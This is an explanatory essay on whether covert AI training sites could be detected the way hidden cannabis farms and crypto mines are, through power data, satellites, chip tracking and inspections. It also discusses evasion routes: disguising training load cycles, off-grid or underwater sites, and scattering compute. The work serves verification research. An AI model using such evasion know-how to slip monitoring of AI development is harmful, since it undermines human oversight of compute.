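In September 2026, Lithuanian prosecutors sent to court a case against a 46-year-old man from Jonava, whom they accuse of using his employer's electricity to mine cryptocurrency. According to Lrytas' *Jonavos gyventojas kaltinamas bendrovės elektros energijos naudojimusi virtualiųjų valiutų gavybai* (2026), he worked as a power engineer in a factory workshop that made urea, a chemical used in fertilizer. Prosecutors say he connected at least 33 machines in a side room between January 2019 and February 2024, and that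 the machines used at least 1,203,340 kWh, worth €128,603.

This is an average load of 27 kW, about as much as 23 American homes use. In a house, it would have stood out on any list of heavy users. If the factory drew a hypothetical 10 MW, the mine would have added less than 0.3 percent, and ordinary changes in production would have hidden it. The load averages only about 0.8 kW per machine, so the machines were either much smaller than current models or did not all run the whole time.

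An energy balance would not have exposed this mine, because the company paid for the power. The company could have compared the workshop's consumption with its output, or measured the supply to individual rooms. But the accused was a power engineer in that workshop, so he may have been among those best placed to notice the excess. It is unclear how the mine was discovered.

### Help from insiders

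A power company employee, like the suspect in Voronezh, may know how the company searches for theft. An official can change or ignore the records, as happened in Fuzhou. Better meters there would not have exposed the mine to anyone who relied on the city's statistics.

Bribery adds people who could report the operation, and it may leave a trail of payments. Researchers can't easily tell how common such bribery is, because the records they study leave out sites that insiders hid successfully.

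### Generators and a remote dam

A generator keeps a site off the grid, but it needs fuel. If a diesel generator produces about 3.5 kWh per liter, a farm with 36 lamps would use about 1,000 liters a week for the lamps alone. Someone has to deliver the fuel, and neighbors may notice the engine's noise and exhaust.

Growers can afford diesel power more easily than miners can. At $1 a liter, the fuel would cost about 29 US cents per kWh. Diplock and Plecas assumed that one lamp produces a pound of cannabis per crop, worth C$2,000 in the domestic market, or about C$1.59 for each kWh the lamp uses. If the machines in Johor each drew 3.3 kW, they earned about 11 to 14 US cents per kWh, less than half of what diesel power would have cost.

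Miners who want to stay away from towns need a cheap source of power nearby. In September 2026, Mexican officials found a mine near the Nuevo Necaxa hydroelectric dam in the Sierra Norte, a mountainous part of the state of Puebla. The state's security minister, Francisco Sánchez, said miners choose isolated places because the machines are noisy and use a lot of energy, according to Mexico News Daily's *Authorities seize 300 computers from cryptomining farm siphoning power from Puebla grid*. In unomásuno's *Desmantelan en Puebla una granja de criptomonedas conectada ilegalmente a una presa* (2026), Sánchez adds that this had alerted officials, who were already watching the area because of the dam. A large power connection helped them find the site.

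The first reports mentioned about 300 machines. The navy later counted 1,032 and said both figures referred to the same property, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Fueron más de mil los equipos asegurados en granja de criptomonedas* (2026). If each machine drew 3.3 kW, together they would have drawn about 3.4 MW. Officials initially said the miners had tapped the hydroelectric complex, but in mid-September investigators were still trying to find out where the electricity came from.

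The remote location also made it easier to find another mine, because few other things in a mountain forest could explain so much heat. The navy flew drones over the area and detected a similar pattern of heat about 4.3 kilometers away, according to Cuarto Poder's *Aseguran 50 equipos de criptomonedas al ejecutar cateo*. Officials seized 50 machines there and detained one man. Local media said that a transformer at the site was connected directly to the public grid without a meter, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026).

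The miners also made the search easier by clustering in one region. The September site was the fourth officials had found there since early 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid*. An electricians' union owned the building that housed one of the earlier mines, although this alone does not prove the union was involved.

### Who noticed the farms first?

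Chin and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how police first heard about hidden sites. The table shows the percentage of files that began with each source.

| Source of the first lead | 1997 | January–June 2000 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime Stoppers, an anonymous tip line | 36 | 17 | 22 |
| Landlords | 11 | 22 | 19 |
| BC Hydro | 24 | 10 | 15 |
| Police investigations into the farm itself | 4 | 15 | 11 |
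| Police responding to another crime | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Police serving a warrant | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Fire department | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Routine checks | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Neighbors, relatives and others | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Nearly half of the leads came from tips or from landlords, neighbors and other members of the public. Police came across another 22 percent while responding to other crimes, serving warrants or making routine checks. The electric utility, BC Hydro, supplied only 15 percent. A separate breakdown by town implies that BC Hydro's share was about 19 percent, but the percentages for Richmond add up to 123, so the yearly figures used here are probably more reliable.

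BC Hydro's share fell by more than half because the total number of files grew faster than the number of farms it reported. Based on the percentages, the utility provided about 43 leads in 1997, 48 in 1999, and 30 in the first six months of 2000. It was also finding more theft. It investigated 712 cases in the year to March 2000. Previously, it had known of only 200 to 250 cannabis farms a year that stole power. Chin and colleagues note that BC Hydro and the police may simply have been searching harder.

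These shares depend heavily on how officials search. In Sacramento, where police received regular lists from SMUD, nearly all investigations began with electricity data, according to the city. The British Columbia files date from before the province gave towns access to lists of heavy users and before BC Hydro installed smart meters. The shares might have been very different ten years later, even for the same farms.

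The British Columbia figures also show who reported a farm but not what they noticed, so we can't tell how many tips began with a smell. Local Government Lawyer's *ACPO warns local authorities and social landlords* summarizes a British police chiefs' report that lists strong smells, hot walls, condensation, blacked-out windows and unusual numbers of visitors as signs of a farm. Crimestoppers' *Cannabis cultivation*, a page by a British charity that takes anonymous tips, adds noisy fans, birds gathering on the roof, and snow that melts unusually quickly. Several of these signs come from the heat of the lamps, so a bypass or a generator doesn't remove them. Mines also produce heat and fan noise, but no smell.

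Investigators told Chin and colleagues that competing criminals might have made some of the anonymous calls. About 91 percent of the complaints that police investigated proved correct. That figure includes farms officers had already seen during other work and places where they found only traces of past growing.

A farm could keep operating for months even after someone reported it. The average time between a Crime Stoppers tip and the resulting search rose from 20 days in 1997 to 65 in 1999. A grower can produce a crop in about three months, and investigators said they often arrived too late to seize anything when they took longer than that. By late 2000, police had yet to investigate 24 percent of the complaints from the first half of that year.

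### How many sites did nobody find?

Police files and news reports describe the operations that failed to stay hidden. Even if landlords exposed 20 percent of known farms, they would not necessarily notice 20 percent of all farms, because growers with inattentive landlords are less likely to appear in the files. Likewise, the cases in this section show how some methods failed, but not how often they worked.

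To estimate the number of undetected farms, researchers have to make assumptions about growers nobody has observed. Diplock and Plecas based their estimate for British Columbia on a model by the economist Stephen Easton, which assumes that people keep entering the business until the risk of getting caught cancels out the extra profit. Under this assumption, higher profits imply a higher risk of getting caught, and therefore fewer undetected farms for each one the police find.

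Their inputs were the 2,113 indoor farms that police found in British Columbia in 2010, a crop worth 1.5 times what it cost to grow, and a return of 10 percent from a legal business. The formula printed in their paper lacks a minus sign, but with the sign restored it gives their result:

2,113 × (1 + 1.5) ÷ (1.5 − 1 − 0.1) = 13,206 farms

Police would therefore have found about 16 percent of the farms that year. But small changes in the assumptions change the estimate a lot. In earlier work, the researchers had found that a crop was worth 1.41 times its cost. With that ratio, the estimate rises to about 16,400 farms.

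The formula also implies that a grower who gets caught loses the crop and pays a penalty equal to the cost of growing it. This may overstate the penalty, because in the files from 1997 to 2000, police seized plants or equipment without charging anyone in about 40 percent of the complaints they investigated. If growers expected to lose only the crop, the estimate would fall to about 7,900 farms, of which police would have found 27 percent.

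Another approach, called capture-recapture, estimates the number of growers from how many police catch more than once. If police rarely catch the same grower twice, there are probably many others they have never caught. Applied to police data from 2003, this method gave an estimate of about 11,500 farms in British Columbia, compared with 12,500 from Easton's model. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the methods use different information, but both start from the cases police found.

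Police officers' estimates were much higher. Around 2000, officers told Chin and colleagues informally that there could be at least 4,000 farms in Vancouver and at least as many in each of four neighboring municipalities, including Surrey. Surrey's police opened 242 files in 1999, about 6 percent of the officers' estimate for Surrey. The officers' figures add up to at least 20,000 farms in the five municipalities, far more than Diplock and Plecas later estimated for the whole province.

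## Would a hidden AI training site stand out in the same way?

A large AI training site uses far more power than a hidden farm or mine, so in one respect it should be much easier to find. But its neighbors may use just as much power, and its owner has little reason to steal any, so several clues that exposed growers and miners would be missing.

| | Grow house | Hidden mine | AI training site |
|---|---|---|---|
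| Size | 22 to 36 kW of lamps in typical British Columbia police cases | About 80 kW per raid in Malaysia | More than 100 MW for the largest training runs |
| Load profile | On and off every 12 hours | Constant | Flat from hour to hour, with a cycle about once a second |
| Surroundings | Homes | Shops, houses and empty buildings | Other data centers, factories or open land |
| Communication between machines | None | Very little | Constant |
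| Cost of hardware | Lamps, fans and air conditioning | About $95,000 for 25 new machines | About $1.5 billion for 100 MW of servers |

The hardware costs come from two articles by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses a mining machine price that works out to about $3,800 for an Antminer S21. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10,000 MW training cluster would need about $150 billion in servers and $90 billion in buildings, which scales down to $1.5 billion and $900 million for 100 MW. Epoch AI also estimates that all the world's bitcoin mining equipment and infrastructure is worth about $30 billion, enough for roughly one gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) AI site.

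### A thousand mines in one place

According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs drew more than 100 MW in 2025, and their power demand had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, still puts the largest run at over 100 MW. At the earlier growth rate, the largest run would have drawn more than 220 MW by then, so either growth has slowed or the companies have revealed too little about their newest runs for outsiders to estimate their power use.

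The average Malaysian raid found about 82 kW of mining machines. A 100 MW training run is equivalent to:

100,000 kW ÷ 82 kW = about 1,200 mines

Whole sites can be much larger than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 MW of IT power, the capacity available to the computers. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, had 946 MW, equal to the load of more than 11,000 Malaysian mines and nearly four times the combined load of all the machines Malaysia seized between 2022 and May 2026.

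These figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may use less power. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the figure for Colossus 2 is too high by that factor, the site would still equal more than 8,000 mines.

A site's size doesn't show how much of its power goes to training. In 2025, training, experiments and inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) each used roughly a third of AI's power, according to Epoch AI. The group forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030.

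### Why size makes a site easier to find

A Malaysian miner can rent a shop and connect 25 machines to its existing supply cable, but nobody could connect a 100 MW site this way. In Kajang, even mines of about 230 kW each apparently made the neighbors' supply fail. A 100 MW site needs a high-voltage connection and its own substation, so the utility has to know about it well before the first chip arrives. Epoch AI reports that connection requests for 200 MW or more take more than 55 months to go through.

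Much of the equipment stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognize substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with fans several feet across. At Colossus, an earlier data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's xAI, the local utility had already marked two substations on a satellite image and given their capacities. A third was about the same size as the larger of the two, which suggested another 150 MW and matched the additional power xAI had requested.

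Cooling equipment gives a rougher estimate. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at Colossus and estimated that the site used between 200 and 500 MW, compared with its published capacity of 300 MW. The heat may also be visible. The larger of the mines that Mexican officials found in the Puebla mountains drew perhaps 3.4 MW, and a 100 MW site would give off about 30 times as much heat.

Construction also takes long enough for satellites to photograph it repeatedly. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations.

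In both cases, analysts already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images a poor way to find data centers from scratch, and it studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in ordinary-looking buildings. Epoch AI finds most of its candidates through company announcements, news reports and other records, then examines the images. By September 2026 it had found 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half was elsewhere, though most of its owners were probably not trying to hide it.

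### Heavy use where heavy use is normal

A cannabis farm with sixteen lamps stands out because the houses around it use about 1 kW each. An AI site may be next to lawful data centers that use as much power as it does, or share a supply with a factory. The Maaden aluminum smelter, for example, uses about 1,200 MW, so a 100 MW cluster on the same supply would add about 8 percent. Someone who saw only the total might mistake that for higher production. A urea factory's power use could have helped hide the much smaller mining operation that a Lithuanian engineer was accused of running inside it.

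Utilities also expect heavy use at former bitcoin mines. Some miners now earn more from their grid connections than from bitcoin. According to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real*, the American companies CleanSpark and MARA are converting their sites for AI data centers, and miners are signing leases worth $6.6 billion with technology companies. These deals are public, but a covert conversion would be hard to find in billing records. A mine that drew a constant 100 MW last year and an AI site that draws 100 MW this year look almost identical on a monthly bill, so comparing the customer's use with its own past would find nothing unusual.

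Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training would change the building more than the electricity bill. The owner would have to replace all the mining machines and probably rebuild much of the site. Epoch AI cites a mining company's estimate of $750,000 per megawatt for a mine's infrastructure, while data center builders charge about $12 million per megawatt. The mine already has a grid connection, but most of the difference would still have to go into construction, which people nearby could see.

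A hidden AI site would also be unlikely to steal its power. For the miners in Johor, paying for electricity would have taken 70 to 90 percent of their revenue. A 100 MW site running all year would use 876 million kWh. Even at the average US household price, that would cost about $145 million, or 6 percent of the $2.4 billion its servers and buildings would cost. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) makes the same point about the industry as a whole: companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. An energy balance would therefore not help find the site.

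### Power that never enters the utility's books

The site may not have a utility bill. AI companies have struggled to get grid connections quickly enough, so many now generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days this way. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1,000 MW of off-grid generation. By January 2026, the largest proposals were for campuses of several thousand megawatts that would build and run their own off-grid supply, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

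On-site generation is much harder to conceal at a 100 MW AI training site than at a cannabis farm. Diesel generators produce about 3.5 kWh per liter, so they would burn nearly 700,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker loads. Gas turbines don't need tanker deliveries, but they do need a pipeline, and the gas supplier would have a record of the site even if the electricity company did not.

Turbines are also visible and pollute the air. In 2024, xAI received permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus. By April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning gas, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods. But xAI had never hidden the data center, and someone had chartered the plane to photograph it. The case shows that people can check a known site's generators,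 but it is weaker evidence that they would notice an unknown site.

### What a faster meter could record

AI training has a distinctive load pattern, but a smart meter is too slow to record it. The chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. An hourly reading averages roughly 3,600 cycles, so the load profile would look as flat as a cryptocurrency mine's.

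Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a faster meter on a data center's main supply could detect the cycle. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Because the length of the cycle drifts, for example when chips overheat or a network link becomes congested, they used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of cases in which the site was mainly doing inference.

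A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three false alarms every day. Combining a whole day's readings works better. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might disguise the cycle, and only one defeated the method over five minutes. Over a day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed by 93 to 267 percent.

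All of the study's power data are simulated, but there is independent evidence that real swings are large enough to reach the meter. *From Barrier to Bridge*, a 2026 paper on data centers and the grid, explains that chips in a training job work in lockstep, so the same sudden changes in load reach the substation and the grid connection. It also quotes a Texas grid official who compared these "very fast, very large ramps" to those of steel mills. The comparison points to a weakness of the method, because any load that cycles like training can set off the detector.

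The absence of a strong cycle would not prove much either, because a lawful operator might smooth out swings in its load to reduce stress on the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes using energy storage to do this.

Peak power use is a cruder clue. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements in which training left about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks, compared with 21 percent for inference. A site that does both would fall somewhere in between. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead considers how much computing a site could have done given its power readings, and calls it an open question how tight a limit such readings can set.

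All these methods need a meter at a site that someone has already chosen to monitor, so they would not find a data center that nobody knows about. They could help check what a known data center is doing, much as the recorder on Daniel Gomboc's supply line helped police check a house they already suspected.

### Why mining spreads out more easily than training

Mining machines work without using each other's results. Each exchanges only short messages with its pool, so ten shops with 25 machines each can earn as much as one warehouse with 250. This is why miners in Malaysia and China could scatter their machines among small buildings without losing output.

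Training chips depend on each other's results. Each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The chips then have to combine their results before they start the next batch. A large model has so many parameters that this exchange requires very fast connections. For DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, a single exchange over a typical home internet connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI.

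Companies can train across several large sites if they connect them with dedicated fiber-optic cable. Nvidia has tested this with two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google has trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI worked out how a company might spread a 10,000 MW training run among 23 US sites. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of construction, and training would take at most 5 percent longer. But even the smallest site would draw 300 MW, as much as about 3,700 Malaysian mines, so spreading out the training would do little to hide it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a network adds engineering problems and requires more permits.

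Other research reduces the need for fast connections. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on many batches before combining its results with the others. In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced a version that also lets sites continue without waiting for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections already available to data centers. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronized training over similar distances. In a comparison on standard tests, models trained with the new method had an average accuracy of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

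These experiments were far smaller than the largest training runs. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), models failures among as many as 2.4 million chips, but the researchers physically used only thousands. Projects that train over the ordinary internet are also much smaller. As of December 2025, the largest had used about one-thousandth as much computing as the biggest conventional runs, according to Epoch AI. The computing used by internet projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional training. If both trends continued, internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

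Epoch AI thinks training of that size over the internet is technically feasible, but that volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. That forecast is reasonable for open projects, but it applies less to a government that already has the chips and wants to hide their use. Such a government might also accept a loss of efficiency that a company would not. Results generally get worse as the number of sites grows, so a developer who spreads out, unlike a miner, needs more computing power for the same result.

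Researchers disagree about how much this should worry regulators. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that the largest data centers are too big to hide, but that training spread among many small sites could escape electrical and thermal detection. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate AI computing, consider such fears overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that even if the number of data centers grows, only about a dozen companies own them. A regulator can ask each of these companies for a list of its sites, which is reassuring if they obey the law but less so if an owner would leave a site off the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses mainly on governments that try to cheat, and says that monitoring even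 relatively small data centers may be necessary.

### A few hundred sites instead of millions of homes

If training stays in large sites, investigators have far fewer places to check than a utility looking for cannabis farms. Uptime Intelligence has identified more than 350 publicly announced projects since early 2021 for data center campuses that would use more than 100 MW, though not all are complete. If 350 such sites exist and one hides a prohibited training run, the base rate is about 0.3 percent, only slightly better than the 0.1 percent in the earlier example of a city with 100 farms.

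A test with the same catch rate of 90 percent and false-positive rate of 1 percent would flag three or four innocent sites on average, and would have a 90 percent chance of flagging the prohibited one. Only about one flag in five would be right, but the list would have four or five entries instead of 1,089, so investigators could visit every one. They could perhaps visit all 350 sites without any test. Surrey's team dealt with 1,144 homes in less than five years, although a data center takes much longer to inspect than a house.

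The 1 percent error rate is too optimistic if many of the sites train AI models legally. If 100 of them did, a perfect test for training would flag 101 sites, 100 of them innocent. The lawful runs and the prohibited one could have the same load profile, in which case investigators would need to know which runs each site was allowed to carry out.

The hidden site also has to be among the places investigators check. Uptime Intelligence counted projects that companies had announced, and someone hiding a data center will not announce it. Investigators would need a list of all large loads, including factories and sites with their own generators, to find those without a convincing explanation.

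That list grows quickly as the sites get smaller. By Parshall's figures, a search for steady loads among US commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW would flag between 14 and 7,100 innocent ones.

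## Who would look for a hidden AI site, and with what records?

Someone would have to compile that list of unexplained loads and then visit the addresses on it. In the cannabis and mining cases, utilities and police shared this work, and four conditions helped them. Utilities had losses to recover if growers or miners were stealing power. They also kept records of every customer. Investigators had already confirmed some farms and mines, so they knew what to look for. Police could enter buildings, usually with a warrant.

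Few searches met all four conditions. SMUD lost nothing to growers who paid their bills, and it searched because the police asked. Versant, in Maine, wanted to report suspects on its own initiative, but state regulators refused to let it. Whether a search for a hidden AI site would meet the conditions depends on who is hiding it.

| Condition | A company hides a site from its own government | A government hides a site from other states |
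|---|---|---|
| A utility with losses to recover | Unlikely, because the company would probably pay for its power | Unlikely, and the utility may answer to the government |
| Records of every customer | Yes, unless the site generates its own power | They exist, but other states cannot demand them |
| Confirmed examples | Many lawful data centers, but apparently no covert ones | The same |
| Power to enter the building | Yes, usually with a warrant | Only if an agreement allows it |

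### When a company hides a site from its government

A utility has little reason to question a customer that draws 100 MW and pays on time. The government would probably have to order utilities to report such customers, much as British Columbia lets towns request lists of high-consumption homes. A reporting rule for sites above 10 MW would raise fewer privacy objections because it would not cover homes. The list would also be fairly short. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. The list would also include smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and many cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 US cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

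Learning from confirmed cases would be harder for covert AI training than for cannabis growing. The Berkeley researchers could train their model on unlicensed cannabis farms that the authorities had already found. There seems to be no public record of anyone finding a covert AI training site, so developers would have to train a detector on lawful data centers, whose owners had no reason to disguise their power use.

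Entering the building would also reveal less at a suspected AI site than at a suspected mine. The officers who cut through the door in Klang found 50 mining machines, which were enough to identify the operation. An inspector in a data center would see racks of servers that look the same whether or not the government has approved the training run.

A company may be able to hide its AI training without hiding the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center may leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it". AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the details secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and names Google as the owner of the chips. It lists Google DeepMind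 as the likely user, but marks this as speculative. A government could learn more than Epoch AI by demanding the rental contracts and the records of what the chips computed, although a dishonest company could falsify both.

### When a government hides a site from other states

A government that hides a site may also control the utility, in which case better meters would only improve records that nobody else can see. The closest earlier case is Fuzhou, where city officials disguised a mine's electricity use. But those officials answered to a national government, and the former party chief went to prison.

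Researchers estimated how much mining survived in China without help from a Chinese utility, but only because most miners' machines contact a pool, which AI training chips don't need to do. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, and the site exchanges little data with the outside world. A run spread over several sites would have to send results between them, which might give intelligence agencies more to look for.

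Other states also cannot get a search warrant, so their inspectors can enter only with the host's consent. Any notice gives the host time to prepare. In Surrey, growers used the notice period to strip their houses of plants and equipment. The operators of a 100 MW data center could not empty it in two days, but they could stop a training run and delete the records much faster than that.

### What proposals for AI agreements say about power

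*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to detect an unauthorized data center or training run. One state could obtain another's grid data through espionage, or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. It could then roughly estimate how much computing a site does from the energy reaching it, and compare that estimate with the agreed limit.

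They call the method plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". An operator could disguise the load as another heavy use of electricity or put the data center inside a power plant. Detailed data would be hard to obtain, and rough measurements might reveal only large violations.

Wasil and colleagues take their precedent from economists, who have compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that officials were exaggerating the growth. This works only if the energy figures are more accurate than the growth figures, and officials in Fuzhou falsified energy figures too. Hidden cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines would have been a better precedent, at least for a utility searching its own grid, but the paper does not discuss them. It mentions mining only when describing a different method, in which chips report their own misuse. It notes that Nvidia once sold graphics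 cards that could detect when someone was using them to mine Ethereum.

Researchers disagree about whether one state could monitor another's energy use on its own. Wasil and colleagues class it among the methods that need little or no access, while *How to Catch a GPU* says it requires the utility's cooperation. The earlier cases support the second view, because when power data led to a cannabis farm or a cryptocurrency mine, the data nearly always came from whoever ran the grid.

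*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centers. It considers a training run spread over 20 sites, each with 5,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. The paper considers that too little for power data to be useful. Computing per watt has also been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a site could do the same work with only about 1.5 MW three years later. Chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make them.

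But 6 MW is a lot for a local utility. It is more than 70 times the average load Malaysian officials found per raid on miners, and nearly twice the drop in load in the Dagestan experiment. A utility would almost certainly know a customer of that size by name. The argument depends on the utility not helping to find the site, which is reasonable to assume in a paper about well-resourced states that want to cheat. The paper accepts that watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation.

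*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives power data a narrower role. It suggests that if an agreement required states to declare their data centers, grid data could reveal undeclared sites. The data would reveal very little about what the computers were doing.

States would be reluctant to share such data because detailed knowledge of a power grid has strategic value. Harack and colleagues suggest that a data center that both sides trust could compare one state's declaration with the other's estimates and report only the result. Even then, the inspecting state might work out where the other's major loads are by choosing its estimates carefully, and the inspected state might learn how much its rival already knew.

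*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining power monitoring with chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections. Its draft treaty prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At roughly 1 kW per chip, including the rest of the server, 16 H100s would draw 16 kW, the same as the sixteen sodium lamps in the earlier garage example. A violation just above this limit would be as hard to find from power data as a small cannabis farm, and might be harder because the chips could run around the clock, like a shop's refrigerators.

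Two of the three studies from 2026 make little or no use of the cannabis and mining cases. *How to Catch a GPU* cites American cryptocurrency mines only as loads that investigators might mistake for an AI site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites no cases of either kind. The third, Parshall's study of hidden AI chips, uses Sacramento's thresholds, the Dagestan experiment and utilities' records of power theft as evidence of what a grid operator can detect.

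### Can a determined state hide the power supply?

Wasil and colleagues argue that a site's energy needs are difficult to hide even if the building is out of sight, especially for large-scale AI. Rahman also considers the largest data centers too big to conceal. Their cooling equipment makes them harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that a program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every one above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

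Cooling towers help explain the difference. A 10 MW AI site can fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers is unusual. A 1 MW site, however, can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hotel or supermarket.

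However, these figures come from data centers that nobody was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* says that deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent cannot be ruled out, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Such sites would draw roughly 10 to 100 MW. A state could generate this power itself, and some already have suitable equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

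Teague and colleagues examined an extreme form of concealment, a training run with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that a submarine cable could feasibly supply the 150 to 200 MW needed and that seawater would make cooling easier. In most open coastal waters, the heat would probably not be noticeable from space. Maintenance was the main obstacle. They concluded that a state would find it easier to hide a data center underground, with its own power supply, or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

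The cannabis and mining cases partly support each side. Mexican officials found a mine of perhaps 3.4 MW in the mountains of Puebla partly because of its large power connection, and a 100 MW site would need a far larger one. But China apparently still has about 2,300 MW of mining five years after its ban, although its government controls the grid and wanted the mines closed. Miners there survived by using small, scattered sites, some off the grid. AI developers would find this harder to do, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a government might accept a 30 percent higher cost to keep a run secret.

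On this evidence, even a state would struggle to hide a single site of more than 100 MW, particularly during construction, but other countries could well miss a group of 5 MW sites. For sizes in between, detection depends largely on what intelligence agencies can do, and little of that is public. In all the earlier cases, at least part of the government wanted to find the site, so none of them tests the hardest situation, in which no part of the government does.

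### What could replace the tip and the search warrant?

Without a utility's help, other states could get their first sign of a site from satellite images, especially during construction. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says it can record activity day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters, according to DataCentreNews UK.

Investigators can use chip sales records much like the energy balance at a transformer, subtracting the chips they can account for from the number that factories made. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and estimates that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. At 1 kW each, a million chips would draw 1,000 MW, as much as ten 100 MW sites. As with a gap at a transformer, the total doesn't show where the missing chips are, but customs and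 bank records might help trace some of them.

Whistleblowers could expose a hidden AI site, as landlords and neighbors exposed many cannabis farms. An AI site would probably have more potential informants than a cryptocurrency mine, which can run in an empty house. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to figures cited by Teague and colleagues. Common repairs, such as cleaning or reseating a network connection, need someone on site. A state could stop its technicians from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

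Inspections agreed between states would have to replace police raids. New START, a now-expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year, and the chemical weapons treaty lets members request one at short notice if they suspect a violation. If a state refused an inspection, other states would become suspicious but could do little else without risking a confrontation. The city of Surrey, by contrast, could cut off power to householders who refused one.
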